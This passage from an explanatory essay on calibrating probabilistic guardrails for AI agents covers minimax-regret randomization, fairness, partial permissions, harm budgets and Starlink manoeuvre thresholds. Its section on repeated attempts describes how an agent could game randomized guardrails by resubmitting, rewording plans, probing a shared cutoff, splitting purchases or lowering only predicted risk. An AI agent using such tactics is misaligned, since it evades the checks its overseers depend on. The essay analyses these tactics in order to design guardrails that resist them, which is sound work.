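The economist Charles Manski has proposed such a rule for people who know only a range for the probability. *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness* (Manski, 2009) considers a planner who can keep a familiar treatment or introduce a new one whose value is uncertain. The planner chooses the mixture of the two with the smallest maximum regret, a criterion called minimax regret.

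Take the harm interval of 0.6% to 1.8% from the discussion of credal sets, and let t be the chance of release. If the true probability is 0.6%, a release is worth 0.4, and the guardrail forgoes this whenever it withholds, so the expected regret is 0.4(1 − t). If the true probability is 1.8%, a release loses 0.8, and the expected regret is 0.8t. Probabilities inside the interval give smaller regrets. Raising t lowers one of these regrets and raises the other, so the maximum is smallest when they are equal:

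0.4(1 − t) = 0.8t, which gives t = 1/3.

In general, when the interval contains the cutoff, the guardrail releases with probability

(c − lower)/(upper − lower).

The maximum expected regret here is about 0.27, compared with 0.8 if the guardrail always released the action and 0.4 if it always withheld it. The worst-case rule always withholds the action here because it ignores the gain that the guardrail might miss.

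If the interval runs from δ below the prediction to δ above it, the formula becomes (c + δ − q)/(2δ), a linear ramp of width 2δ centred on the cutoff. In the running example, it is the ramp from 0.8% to 1.2%, so minimax regret gives a reason for that width. A more accurate predictor justifies a steeper ramp, and an exact one justifies a single cutoff.

The formula gives equal weight to regret from a wrong release and regret from a wrong refusal. Manski sees no intrinsic reason to favour the familiar option, but a designer may want to. If regret from wrong releases counts four times as much, the chance of release in the example falls from 33% to 11%. As that weight grows, the rule approaches the worst-case rule.

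The formula also sometimes releases actions about which nothing is known. If the interval runs from 0% to 100%, the chance of release is 1%. An agent that proposed a hundred such actions would on average get one through, even if all were certain to cause harm. A designer would need to set a limit for the upper end of the interval, above which the guardrail never releases an action, however low the lower end is.

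Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, calculates how much randomization can help in a real decision. Judges in Utah had sentenced 11% of a group of young offenders to confinement, and the records could not show how each offender would have behaved under the other sentence. The maximum regret was 0.45 for confining everyone and 0.55 for confining nobody, measured as the share who might otherwise have avoided reoffending for two years. By the same calculation, leaving a randomly chosen 45% unconfined would reduce the maximum regret to about 0.25.

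These calculations assume that the planner knows the ends of the interval. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) considers random error in the data together with a gap that no amount of data would close, such as the gap between results from one country and effects in another. In the paper's main example, if the largest possible gap is less than about 1.25 standard deviations of the random error, only one rule minimizes maximum regret, and it is a hard cutoff. The random error already makes the decision vary, so there is less to gain from randomizing further. With a larger gap, infinitely many rules minimize maximum regret. One of them, a linear ramp, randomizes over the narrowest range of data.

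For a guardrail near its cutoff, this means that if the gap is 0.2 points and the random error has a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the best rule is a ramp about 0.38 points wide. If the standard deviation were 0.2 points, a hard cutoff would be best. Montiel Olea and colleagues look beyond worst-case value because, in their setting, a planner who maximizes it keeps the existing policy regardless of the data.

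### One decision or many

These calculations average regret over the possible draws. After the draw, the guardrail either releases or withholds the action, and the regret of that decision can be as high as 0.8. For a single irreversible action, such as deleting a database, there are no other draws to offset a bad one.

The argument is stronger when many similar decisions depend on the same unknown probability. Suppose an agent proposes 300 actions of one kind, and their shared probability lies between 0.6% and 1.8%. Withholding them all could forgo an expected gain of 120, and releasing them all could bring an expected loss of 240. If the guardrail releases 100 chosen at random, the expected regret is at most 80. Manski compares this to an investor holding both stocks and bonds.

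Releasing some of the actions also produces evidence. In Manski's example, a school district knows that pupils complete an average of 2.7 out of four years of high school under its existing curriculum, but knows nothing about how a new preparatory programme would do. The formula therefore assigns 32.5% of pupils to the programme. As results arrive over four years, the share of new pupils assigned to it rises to 40%, 50% and 70%, and finally to 100% when the programme proves better. Under the worst-case rule, the district would have started with no pupils in the programme and learned nothing about how well it worked.

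A guardrail would learn more slowly because harm is rare. From 100 releases, we would expect 0.6 harmful outcomes at the low end of the interval and 1.8 at the high end, and those numbers are too close to tell apart. After 1,000 releases, the expected numbers would be 6 and 18, and the designer could start to narrow the interval.

### Trying again until the draw succeeds

If an agent can resubmit a proposal, it can keep trying until a randomized rule lets it through. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, note that a randomized classifier that is right 99% of the time on each input will probably make a mistake within a few hundred attempts. On the ramp from 0.8% to 1.2%, an action predicted at 1.18% has a 5% chance of release on each draw, and a 90% chance of being released at least once in 45 independent draws. For a persistent agent, the ramp therefore acts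 much like a single cutoff at 1.2%. A logistic curve without an upper cutoff is worse, since an action predicted at 1.5% would almost certainly pass within a thousand attempts.

The guardrail can prevent this by fixing the draw for each proposal, for example by computing it from the proposal's text and a secret key. The agent then gets the same answer every time. But fixing the draw brings back a hard cutoff, although one that is hidden and differs between proposals. If the draw puts a proposal's cutoff at 1.07%, a retraining that moves the prediction from 1.0699% to 1.0701% changes the decision from release to withhold.

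The agent can also change a few words to get a new draw. Wu and colleagues examined an existing method that gives different inputs unrelated draws, and proved that it can treat similar inputs almost as differently as tossing a coin for each. For example, two actions with predictions of 0.99% and 1% have chances of release that differ by only 2.5 percentage points, but with unrelated draws they receive opposite decisions half the time.

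If the guardrail instead draws one cutoff for all actions, anywhere between 0.8% and 1.2%, these two receive opposite decisions only when the cutoff falls between them, which happens with probability 2.5%. Wu and colleagues proved that no method is better at treating similar actions similarly. But all borderline actions then depend on the same draw, so the total number of releases varies more. An agent could also locate the shared cutoff by submitting plans of varying risk. Drawing a new cutoff every day would limit what it could learn, but would also give it a new chance each day to get a rejected plan approved.

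Wu and colleagues propose a compromise that uses locality-sensitive hashing, which usually gives similar inputs the same code and therefore the same random draw, while dissimilar inputs get unrelated draws. If distances between inputs run from 0 to 1, the method adds at most half the distance, plus a small allowance, to the chance that two inputs receive different decisions. This suits a guardrail well because rewording a plan would seldom produce a new draw, provided the guardrail measures similarity by a plan's effects rather than its wording. Otherwise the agent could get a new draw by describing the same plan very differently.

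### Equal cases with unequal outcomes

Even without repeated attempts, two users who make the same request may get different answers. This seems unfair, but some researchers on fairness recommend randomizing for the opposite reason, to avoid treating similar people very differently. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that if two people are similar for the purpose of a decision, their chances of each outcome must be similar too. When there are only two outcomes, the condition is

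|chance of release for x − chance of release for y| ≤ distance between x and y.

A linear ramp meets this condition if the distance is the difference between the two predictions divided by w, but a single cutoff fails it for two predictions just on either side of the cutoff. Dwork and colleagues look for the rule with the smallest average loss among those that meet the condition. If proposals are evenly spread and predictions are exact, that rule is the linear ramp centred on the break-even point.

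They also offer a stricter condition, which limits the ratio between two people's chances instead of the difference, as differential privacy does. A linear ramp fails this condition near its upper end, where one person's chance can be 1% and another's zero, so the ratio has no limit. The logistic rule meets it. With τ = 0.1 points, a shift of 0.01 points changes the chance of release, and the chance of refusal, by a factor of at most about 1.105.

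Someone still has to define the distance, which Dwork and colleagues call one of the most challenging parts of their approach. They suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organization might propose the measure, which should be public. A guardrail that uses only the predicted harm treats a medical question and a request to change server settings as identical if both predictions are 1%, and not everyone will agree that the two are similar in the relevant sense.

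Equal chances may not satisfy the person who loses the draw. Manski distinguishes equal treatment before the draw from equal treatment after it. He imagines a disease that kills everyone who goes untreated. Only one of the two available treatments works, and doctors don't know which. Giving everyone the same treatment is equal in both senses, but the whole population might die. Giving each treatment to a random half guarantees that half survive, and everyone has the same chance beforehand, though people are treated differently after the draw.

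Manski notes that democratic societies usually expect equality after the fact. People with the same income and deductions must pay the same tax, and few would accept a court that chose sentences by lot. But the United States also selects people at random for tax audits, airport searches and jury duty, and it drafted soldiers for the Vietnam War by lottery. Medical ethics permits randomized trials only when doctors don't know which treatment is better. In *Adaptive partial policy innovation* (2008), Manski makes an exception to his own rule for cases with large fixed costs or moral objections to unequal treatment.

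The comparison with medical trials supports randomizing when the harm interval contains the cutoff, because nobody then knows whether release or refusal is better. It does not support refusing a request at random when the whole interval is below 1%. Someone whose request falls near the cutoff may also prefer a lottery to a fixed rule that always refuses them because of a meaningless difference in the prediction. The guardrail's operator would have to record each draw, since an auditor could not otherwise distinguish an unlucky refusal from a biased one.

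### Releasing part of an action

A designer can avoid the lottery if the action can be applied partially. In Montiel Olea and colleagues' model, the planner chooses what share of a population to expose to a new policy, and the mathematics is the same as for a random choice about the whole population. Suppose an agent proposes to install a patch on 300 servers, and the probability of harm on each is between 0.6% and 1.8%. The guardrail could allow the patch on 100 servers, which has the same maximum expected regret as allowing it on all 300 with probability 1/3. The actual result varies much less if failures on different servers are independent, and breaking 100 servers may be far less serious than breaking all 300 at once.

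Other permissions can vary continuously. Suppose an agent's spending limit falls linearly from 1,000 dollars at a predicted harm of 0.8% to zero at 1.2%. At 1%, the agent may spend 500 dollars, and a shift of 0.01 percentage points in the prediction changes the limit by 25 dollars. Because the limit isn't random, resubmitting a request brings no advantage, and two users with the same prediction get the same limit. The guardrail must still count what the agent has already spent, or the agent could split a large purchase into many small ones.

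Grading works only if the possible harm shrinks along with the permission. An agent allowed to read a third of a database might still find the one password it needs to cause the full harm. A smaller permission can also remove the benefit before it removes the harm, as when installing half of a software update leaves a system unable to start. If no released action may have more than a 1% probability of harm, a smaller permission helps only if it lowers that probability and not just the size of the harm. A patch with a 1.5% chance of breaking each server exceeds this limit even if it is installed on only one server.

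## What each rule costs in useful actions

The number of useful actions a rule gives up depends on how many proposals lie near its cutoff, so the rules must be compared on the same proposals. This comparison uses an invented population of 1,000 proposals with the stakes of the running example. Of these, 840 are routine, each with a 0.1% probability of harm. The other 160 have probabilities spread evenly from 0.4% to 1.2%, with 20 proposals in each tenth of a percentage point. The comparison initially assumes exact predictions.

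### Five rules on one population

A release is worth 1 − 100p on average, so the routine proposals are worth 0.9 each and 756 together. All five rules in the table release the routine proposals and differ only in how they treat the other 160 proposals.

| Rule | Released on average | Of these, above 1% | Total value | Loss compared with the 1% cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff at 1% | 960 | 0 | 792 | 0 |
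| Margin of 0.2 points (cutoff at 0.8%) | 920 | 0 | 788 | 4 |
| Margin plus a ramp from 0.4% to 0.8% | 880 | 0 | 774.7 | 17.3 |
| Ramp centred on 1%, from 0.8% to 1.2% | 960 | 10 | 790.7 | 1.3 |
| Review zone from 0.8% to 1% | 920, with 40 sent to review | 0 | 788 plus the value of the reviews | Depends on the reviewer |

The single cutoff releases 120 of the 160, which adds 36. No rule based on the predictions alone can do better here, because this one releases every action with a positive expected value and no others.

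The margin refuses 40 actions worth an average of 0.1 each, so it loses only 4 in total. It prevents 0.36 harmful releases, or one for about every 110 harmless actions refused. This would be worthwhile only if a harmful action lost more than 110 instead of 99. Adding a ramp below the margin refuses another 40 actions. These are safer, so preventing one more harm takes about 149 harmless refusals.

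The ramp centred on 1% releases as many actions as the single cutoff, but it blocks ten actions below the cutoff and releases ten above it instead. All 20 are close to the break-even point, so the swap loses little.

The value of the review zone depends almost entirely on what the reviewer can find out. If the reviewer is always right and each review reduces the payoff by 0.2, the 40 reviews add about 32 and the total rises to 820. This is higher than the total with the single cutoff because the reviewer has information that the predictions don't include. A reviewer who can only confirm the predictions would approve all 40 actions, which are worth 4 in total, but the reviews would reduce the payoff by 8. The total would be 784, less than with the margin alone.

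A rule that uses the worst case in a set of probabilities has no fixed place in the table, because its result depends on the set. If the upper probability is always twice the prediction, the guardrail refuses every action with a predicted harm probability above 0.5%, releases 860 actions and loses 25. But if one plausible theory gives the routine proposals a harm probability of 1.1%, the guardrail refuses all of them. Hysteresis is not in the table because the guardrail evaluates each of these proposals only once.

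### Wrong predictions, hard limits and crowded cutoffs

Exact predictions give the single cutoff an advantage. The next table shows the results when the predictor understates or overstates every harm probability by 0.2 percentage points (a prediction can't go below zero). The review zone again has a perfect reviewer.

| Rule | Value if predictions are too low | Releases above 1% if too low | Value if predictions are too high |
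|---|---|---|---|
| Single cutoff at 1% | 788 | 40 | 788 |
| Margin of 0.2 points | 792 | 0 | 776 |
| Margin plus a ramp | 786.7 | 0 | 761.3 |
| Ramp centred on 1% | 789.3 | 30 | 786.7 |
| Review zone from 0.8% to 1% | 823.6 | 0 | 807.7 |

If 1% is only a break-even point, the single cutoff is still a good choice because it never loses more than 4, while the margin loses 16 when the predictor overstates harm. If 1% is a hard limit, the single cutoff and the centred ramp are unacceptable, because the cutoff can release 40 actions above the limit and the ramp can release 30. The plain margin is then the best of the rules that need no reviewer.

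With exact predictions, a single cutoff at 1% would satisfy the hard limit without losing any useful actions. The margin loses 4 because the predictions may be wrong. If the error bound fell to 0.1 points, the margin could shrink to match, and the loss would fall to 1.

The results also change when proposals cluster just below the cutoff. Suppose an agent has revised its plans until they pass a 1% cutoff, so that 400 of the 1,000 proposals are spread evenly between 0.8% and 1%, and the other 600 are routine. The single cutoff releases everything, for a total of 580. Suddenly introducing the margin would block all 400 and lose 40, ten times as much as before. The centred ramp would block 100 of them on average and lose about 7. The review zone would send 400 cases to reviewers instead of 40.

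But the agent would probably adapt to the new cutoff as it did to the old one. If it revised the 400 plans until their harm probabilities were between 0.6% and 0.8%, the total under the margin would be 660, higher than any total under the single cutoff. That assumes the revisions lower the real risk and take little effort. If they lowered only the predicted risk, the total would be 580 again and the margin would have prevented no harm.

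### How satellite operators choose a cutoff

Satellite operators face a similar trade-off when they choose the collision probability at which to move a satellite, and some of them publish their numbers. Each manoeuvre uses propellant and may disrupt the satellite's work.

NASA's *Spacecraft Conjunction Assessment and Collision Avoidance Best Practices Handbook* (2026) recommends acting when the probability of collision is above 1 in 10,000. More cautious operators can use 1 in 100,000. According to the handbook, the choice depends on how much risk the operator will tolerate and how many close approaches it can handle. An operator with too many close approaches can use a cutoff ten times higher for those where a collision would produce little debris.

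Waiting can also let an operator cancel a manoeuvre, because most threatening encounters drop to a low level of risk before the closest approach as further tracking improves the estimates. If the manoeuvre is still necessary, though, it will have to be larger. Waiting works like a review zone in which the better information comes from further tracking instead of a reviewer.

SpaceX has several times lowered the collision probability at which it moves Starlink satellites. SpaceX (2022) reported a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 to the US Federal Communications Commission. The latest report, SpaceX (2026), gives 3 in 10 million, about 330 times lower than the industry standard of 1 in 10,000. SpaceX also moves satellites when the predicted distance is too small, so the probability cutoff does not account for every manoeuvre.

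| Six months ending | Collision probability cutoff | Starlink manoeuvres |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | 1 in 100,000 | 13,612 |
| May 2023 | 1 in 100,000 | 25,299 |
| May 2024 | 1 in 1 million | Nearly 50,000 |
| November 2024 | 1 in 1 million | 50,666 |
| May 2025 | Lowered, apparently to 3 in 10 million | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 3 in 10 million | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 3 in 10 million | 207,152 |

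The number of manoeuvres almost doubled between the first two rows, although the cutoff stayed the same. It doubled again by May 2024, mainly because the cutoff was lowered. In Pultarova's *SpaceX Starlink satellites made 50,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers in the past 6 months* (2024), the astronautics professor Hugh Lewis estimated that the satellites would have made about 25,000 manoeuvres at the old cutoff. The fleet had grown from about 5,100 to 6,200 satellites, but he suspected that high solar activity had cleared some debris from their orbits. By his estimate, a cutoff ten times lower only doubled the number of manoeuvres.

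The next jump is harder to explain. *Starlink explains real risks of orbital collision* (Advanced Television, 2025) reports that the total rose from 50,666 maneuvers to 144,404. De Selding points out in *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* that SpaceX lowered its cutoff in the same period, which makes it hard to tell how crowded the orbits had become. If the earlier pattern had held, the lower cutoff alone would have raised the total by less than half, but the total nearly tripled.

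The last two rows can be compared more directly because they share a cutoff. Altagrove's *SpaceX: 148,696 Starlink collision maneuvers* gives it as 3 in 10 million for the half-year to November 2025, the same as in the latest report. The total number of manoeuvres rose by 39% between the two periods. To remove the effect of fleet size, *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* recommends comparing manoeuvres per active satellite per year at a stated cutoff. That rate was 36 in the earlier period, according to *An Orbital House of Cards* (2025). In the later period, SpaceX reported 36 for its first-generation satellites and 46 for its second generation, or about 42 overall. Roughly half of the increase in the total therefore came from having more satellites, and the rest from more manoeuvres per satellite.

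Under the break-even formula, a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 makes sense if a collision is about 10,000 times as bad as a manoeuvre, and a cutoff of 3 in 10 million makes sense if it is about 3.3 million times as bad. The second ratio may be reasonable for SpaceX. Its satellites manoeuvre automatically, so each manoeuvre takes less work, and debris from a collision could threaten the rest of its fleet.

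Even so, many manoeuvres may prevent very few collisions. If all 207,152 encounters had been exactly at the cutoff, avoiding them would have prevented about 0.06 collisions in total. The real figure is probably higher because some encounters were more dangerous. *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) therefore argues that operators should measure how much risk they remove for a given operational cost instead of counting manoeuvres.

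Caution can also make later decisions worse. Pultarova cites a finding by the Commercial Space Operations Center that each manoeuvre makes forecasts of the satellite's path less reliable for several days, with errors of up to 40 kilometres. A guardrail's refusal could have a similar effect if it led an agent to try an unfamiliar alternative that the predictor judged less reliably.

### Why a high rate of prevented harm is not enough

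Developers of AI guardrails need to know both how many harms a cutoff prevents and how many harmless requests it blocks. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) summarises results for several guardrails on AI agents, including AgentSpec, which prevented unsafe executions in over 90% of cases involving code-writing agents. Developers can't tell from that rate alone whether the cutoff is right, because a guardrail that blocked everything would prevent all unsafe executions.

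Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful and that a guardrail stops 90% of the harmful ones. With the stakes of the running example, its benefit per 1,000 requests equals the loss from wrongly refusing about 89 harmless requests. It is worth using if it wrongly refuses fewer than that, or about 8.9% of the 999 harmless requests.

If the developer lowers the cutoff so that the guardrail stops 95% of harmful requests, this saves only about 5 more per 1,000 requests. The change is therefore worthwhile only if it blocks fewer than five additional harmless requests. If it blocked 20 more, the net loss would be 15, even though the guardrail as a whole might still be well worth having.

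Whether a stricter cutoff is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If ten requests in 1,000 were harmful, the same change would save about 50, and 20 more false refusals would be acceptable. Choosing a cutoff from a test set in which half the requests are harmful would therefore make it far too strict for ordinary use. A developer can still use such a set to measure the two error rates, but has to weight them by the share of harmful requests in real use.

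### When acceptable risks add up

A cutoff limits the risk of each action, but an agent may take thousands. If each step has an independent harm probability p, the chance of at least one harm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

In the bandit example, 25 steps at 10% each gave a cumulative chance of 93%. At 1% per step, the cumulative chance is just over 63% after 100 steps.

In the invented population of 1,000 proposals, the single cutoff at 1% allows 1.68 expected harms and an 81% chance of at least one. The margin lowers that chance only to 73%. The 840 routine actions account for half of the expected harm under the single cutoff. They alone have a 57% chance of causing at least one harm, so any cutoff that allows them all leaves the overall chance of harm at 57% or higher.

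If 1% is a break-even point, the accumulated risk is no reason to release fewer actions, because the total value of 792 already includes the losses from harm. The accumulated risk matters when there is a limit on total risk, such as the A_safe budget that Bengio and colleagues propose.

Lewis sees the same problem for Starlink. In Pultarova's *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (2026), he estimates that each manoeuvre leaves a collision probability of about one in a million, and expects SpaceX to have made a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027. Together they would carry a 63% chance of at least one collision. His estimate of the remaining risk seems high for a typical manoeuvre, since the satellites already move when the collision probability reaches 3 in 10 million. NASA advises operators to reduce the probability to about a thirtieth of the cutoff.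 If every Starlink manoeuvre did that, a million of them would carry a total risk of just under 1%. Encounters below the cutoff would add to this, because the satellites do not move for them.

A designer can enforce a limit on total harm probability in two ways. One is per-release allocation, which gives every release an equal share of the total. With a total of 1% and 100 planned releases, each release may have a harm probability of at most 0.01%. This method is simple, but it would block even the routine actions in the invented population.

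With a running budget, the guardrail instead subtracts each released action's harm probability from the budget and stops when too little is left. The chance of any harm is then at most the original budget, whether or not the harms are independent, if each prediction is correct and accounts for everything that has happened so far. The last condition matters because some harms take several actions. An agent might copy a password in one step and use it in another, and a predictor that judged each step separately could miss the danger.

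The total value depends heavily on how the guardrail uses its harm budget. Suppose the designer allows one expected harm per 1,000 proposals. If the guardrail keeps its 1% cutoff and accepts proposals as they arrive, it uses up the budget after about 595 of them and refuses all the rest, including the routine ones, for a total value of about 471. If it lowers the cutoff to 0.57% from the start, the budget lasts for all 1,000 proposals and the value is 773. But to choose that cutoff, the designer has to know roughly what proposals to expect, and a sudden run of risky ones could still exhaust the budget early. Releasing the budget in instalments, such as a tenth for every 100 proposals, would limit the damage.

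Bensalem and colleagues' architecture includes a related control that limits how many steps an agent may take before a checkpoint. If each step carries a 1% chance of harm, a designer who wants to keep the chance of harm between checkpoints below 10% could allow ten steps. The checkpoint helps only if somebody can then detect a developing problem or undo what the agent has done, because restarting the count does not reduce the risk already taken.

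With a budget, unlike a limit on each action, the developer should worry most about prediction errors in the same direction. If the errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, they largely cancel over 900 releases and shift the expected number of harms by only about 0.03. If every prediction is 0.2 points too low, the expected number of harms over the same releases is 1.8 higher than predicted. To guard against this, the guardrail would have to count each routine action as a 0.3% risk instead of 0.1%, and a budget of one expected harm would allow only 333 of them.

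### Building a combined design

These rules can work together if each layer stays within the limits set by earlier ones. Suppose no released action may have a harm probability above 1%, the predictor may be off by 0.2 percentage points, and the budget is one expected harm per 1,000 proposals. The table adds one layer at a time for the invented population, again with exact predictions. One column assumes a perfect reviewer, and another assumes no reviewer, so the guardrail refuses every case it would have sent to one.

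| Layers in place | Released at once | Sent to review | Value with a perfect reviewer | Value with no reviewer | Expected harms from automatic releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, with a cutoff at 0.8% | 920 | 0 | 788 | 788 | 1.32 |
| Plus review from 0.8% to 1% | 920 | 40 | 820 | 788 | 1.32 |
| Plus a ramp between release and review | 900 | 60 | 830 | 783 | 1.17 |
| Plus a total budget of 1 | 873 | 87 | 842 | 773 | 1.00 |

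The margin comes first because it provides the guarantee that no automatic release exceeds 1%.

The review zone keeps that guarantee for automatic releases, but the safety of the actions a person approves depends on the reviewer. An action predicted at 1% may have a true harm probability of 1.2%. The harm rate among approved actions of that kind falls below 1% if the reviewer catches at least 17% of the harmful ones and approves the harmless ones. Even a mediocre reviewer may manage that. If the zone included actions with predicted harm probabilities up to 80%, the reviewer would have to be almost perfect.

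In this design, smoothing raises the chance of review from zero at a prediction of 0.6% to 100% at 0.8%. The random draw decides only whether somebody reviews the action, so a borderline action no longer risks being refused by chance. The guarantee for each action still holds because the chance of review reaches 100% at the margin's cutoff. If it reached 100% only at 1%, the guarantee would fail, because the guardrail could release an action predicted at 0.95% with a true probability of 1.15%. An agent could resubmit a plan until it avoided review, but this would only release an action that the limit already allows. Actions with the same prediction may be treated differently, but the unlucky ones only have to wait for a reviewer. The change from review to refusal at 1% is still abrupt.

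For continuing permissions, a rule that depends on whether access is currently granted can replace the ramp. Such a rule could withdraw access when the estimated risk rises above 0.8% and restore it only when the estimate falls below 0.4%. This also keeps the guarantee for each action, but two users with the same estimated risk between 0.4% and 0.8% may be treated differently because one already has access and the other doesn't.

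The budget is applied last because it depends on what the other layers release. After the first three layers, the automatic releases carry 1.17 expected harms, which is too many. The guardrail therefore shifts the ramp down to between about 0.46% and 0.66% and sends 27 more actions to review. This can only make the rule for each action stricter, but an action that the guardrail would release in the morning may need review in the afternoon, when less of the budget is left. Unlike the margin, the limit on the total requires the predictions to be right on average.

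Every added layer raises the total value if the reviewer is good. Without a good reviewer, the full design is worth 773, which is 19 less than the single cutoff at 1%. An organisation that cannot staff the reviews may therefore do better with just the margin, unless it has a limit on the total.

Bensalem and colleagues also combine layers, but theirs check different things. One checks a plan against the user's intentions and the rules, another checks whether conditions in the world are suitable, and a third monitors the action as it happens. Each layer's guarantee assumes that the previous layer's guarantee holds. If each guarantee has a 99% probability of holding when the earlier ones hold, all three hold with about 97% probability.

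That calculation doesn't apply to the combined guardrail above, because all four of its layers use the same predictor. If the predictor estimates an action's probability of harm at 0.1% when it is really 5%, the action passes the margin, avoids the review zone and the ramp, and uses almost none of the budget. Catching this error would take a check based on other information, such as having a person examine a random sample of the routine actions.
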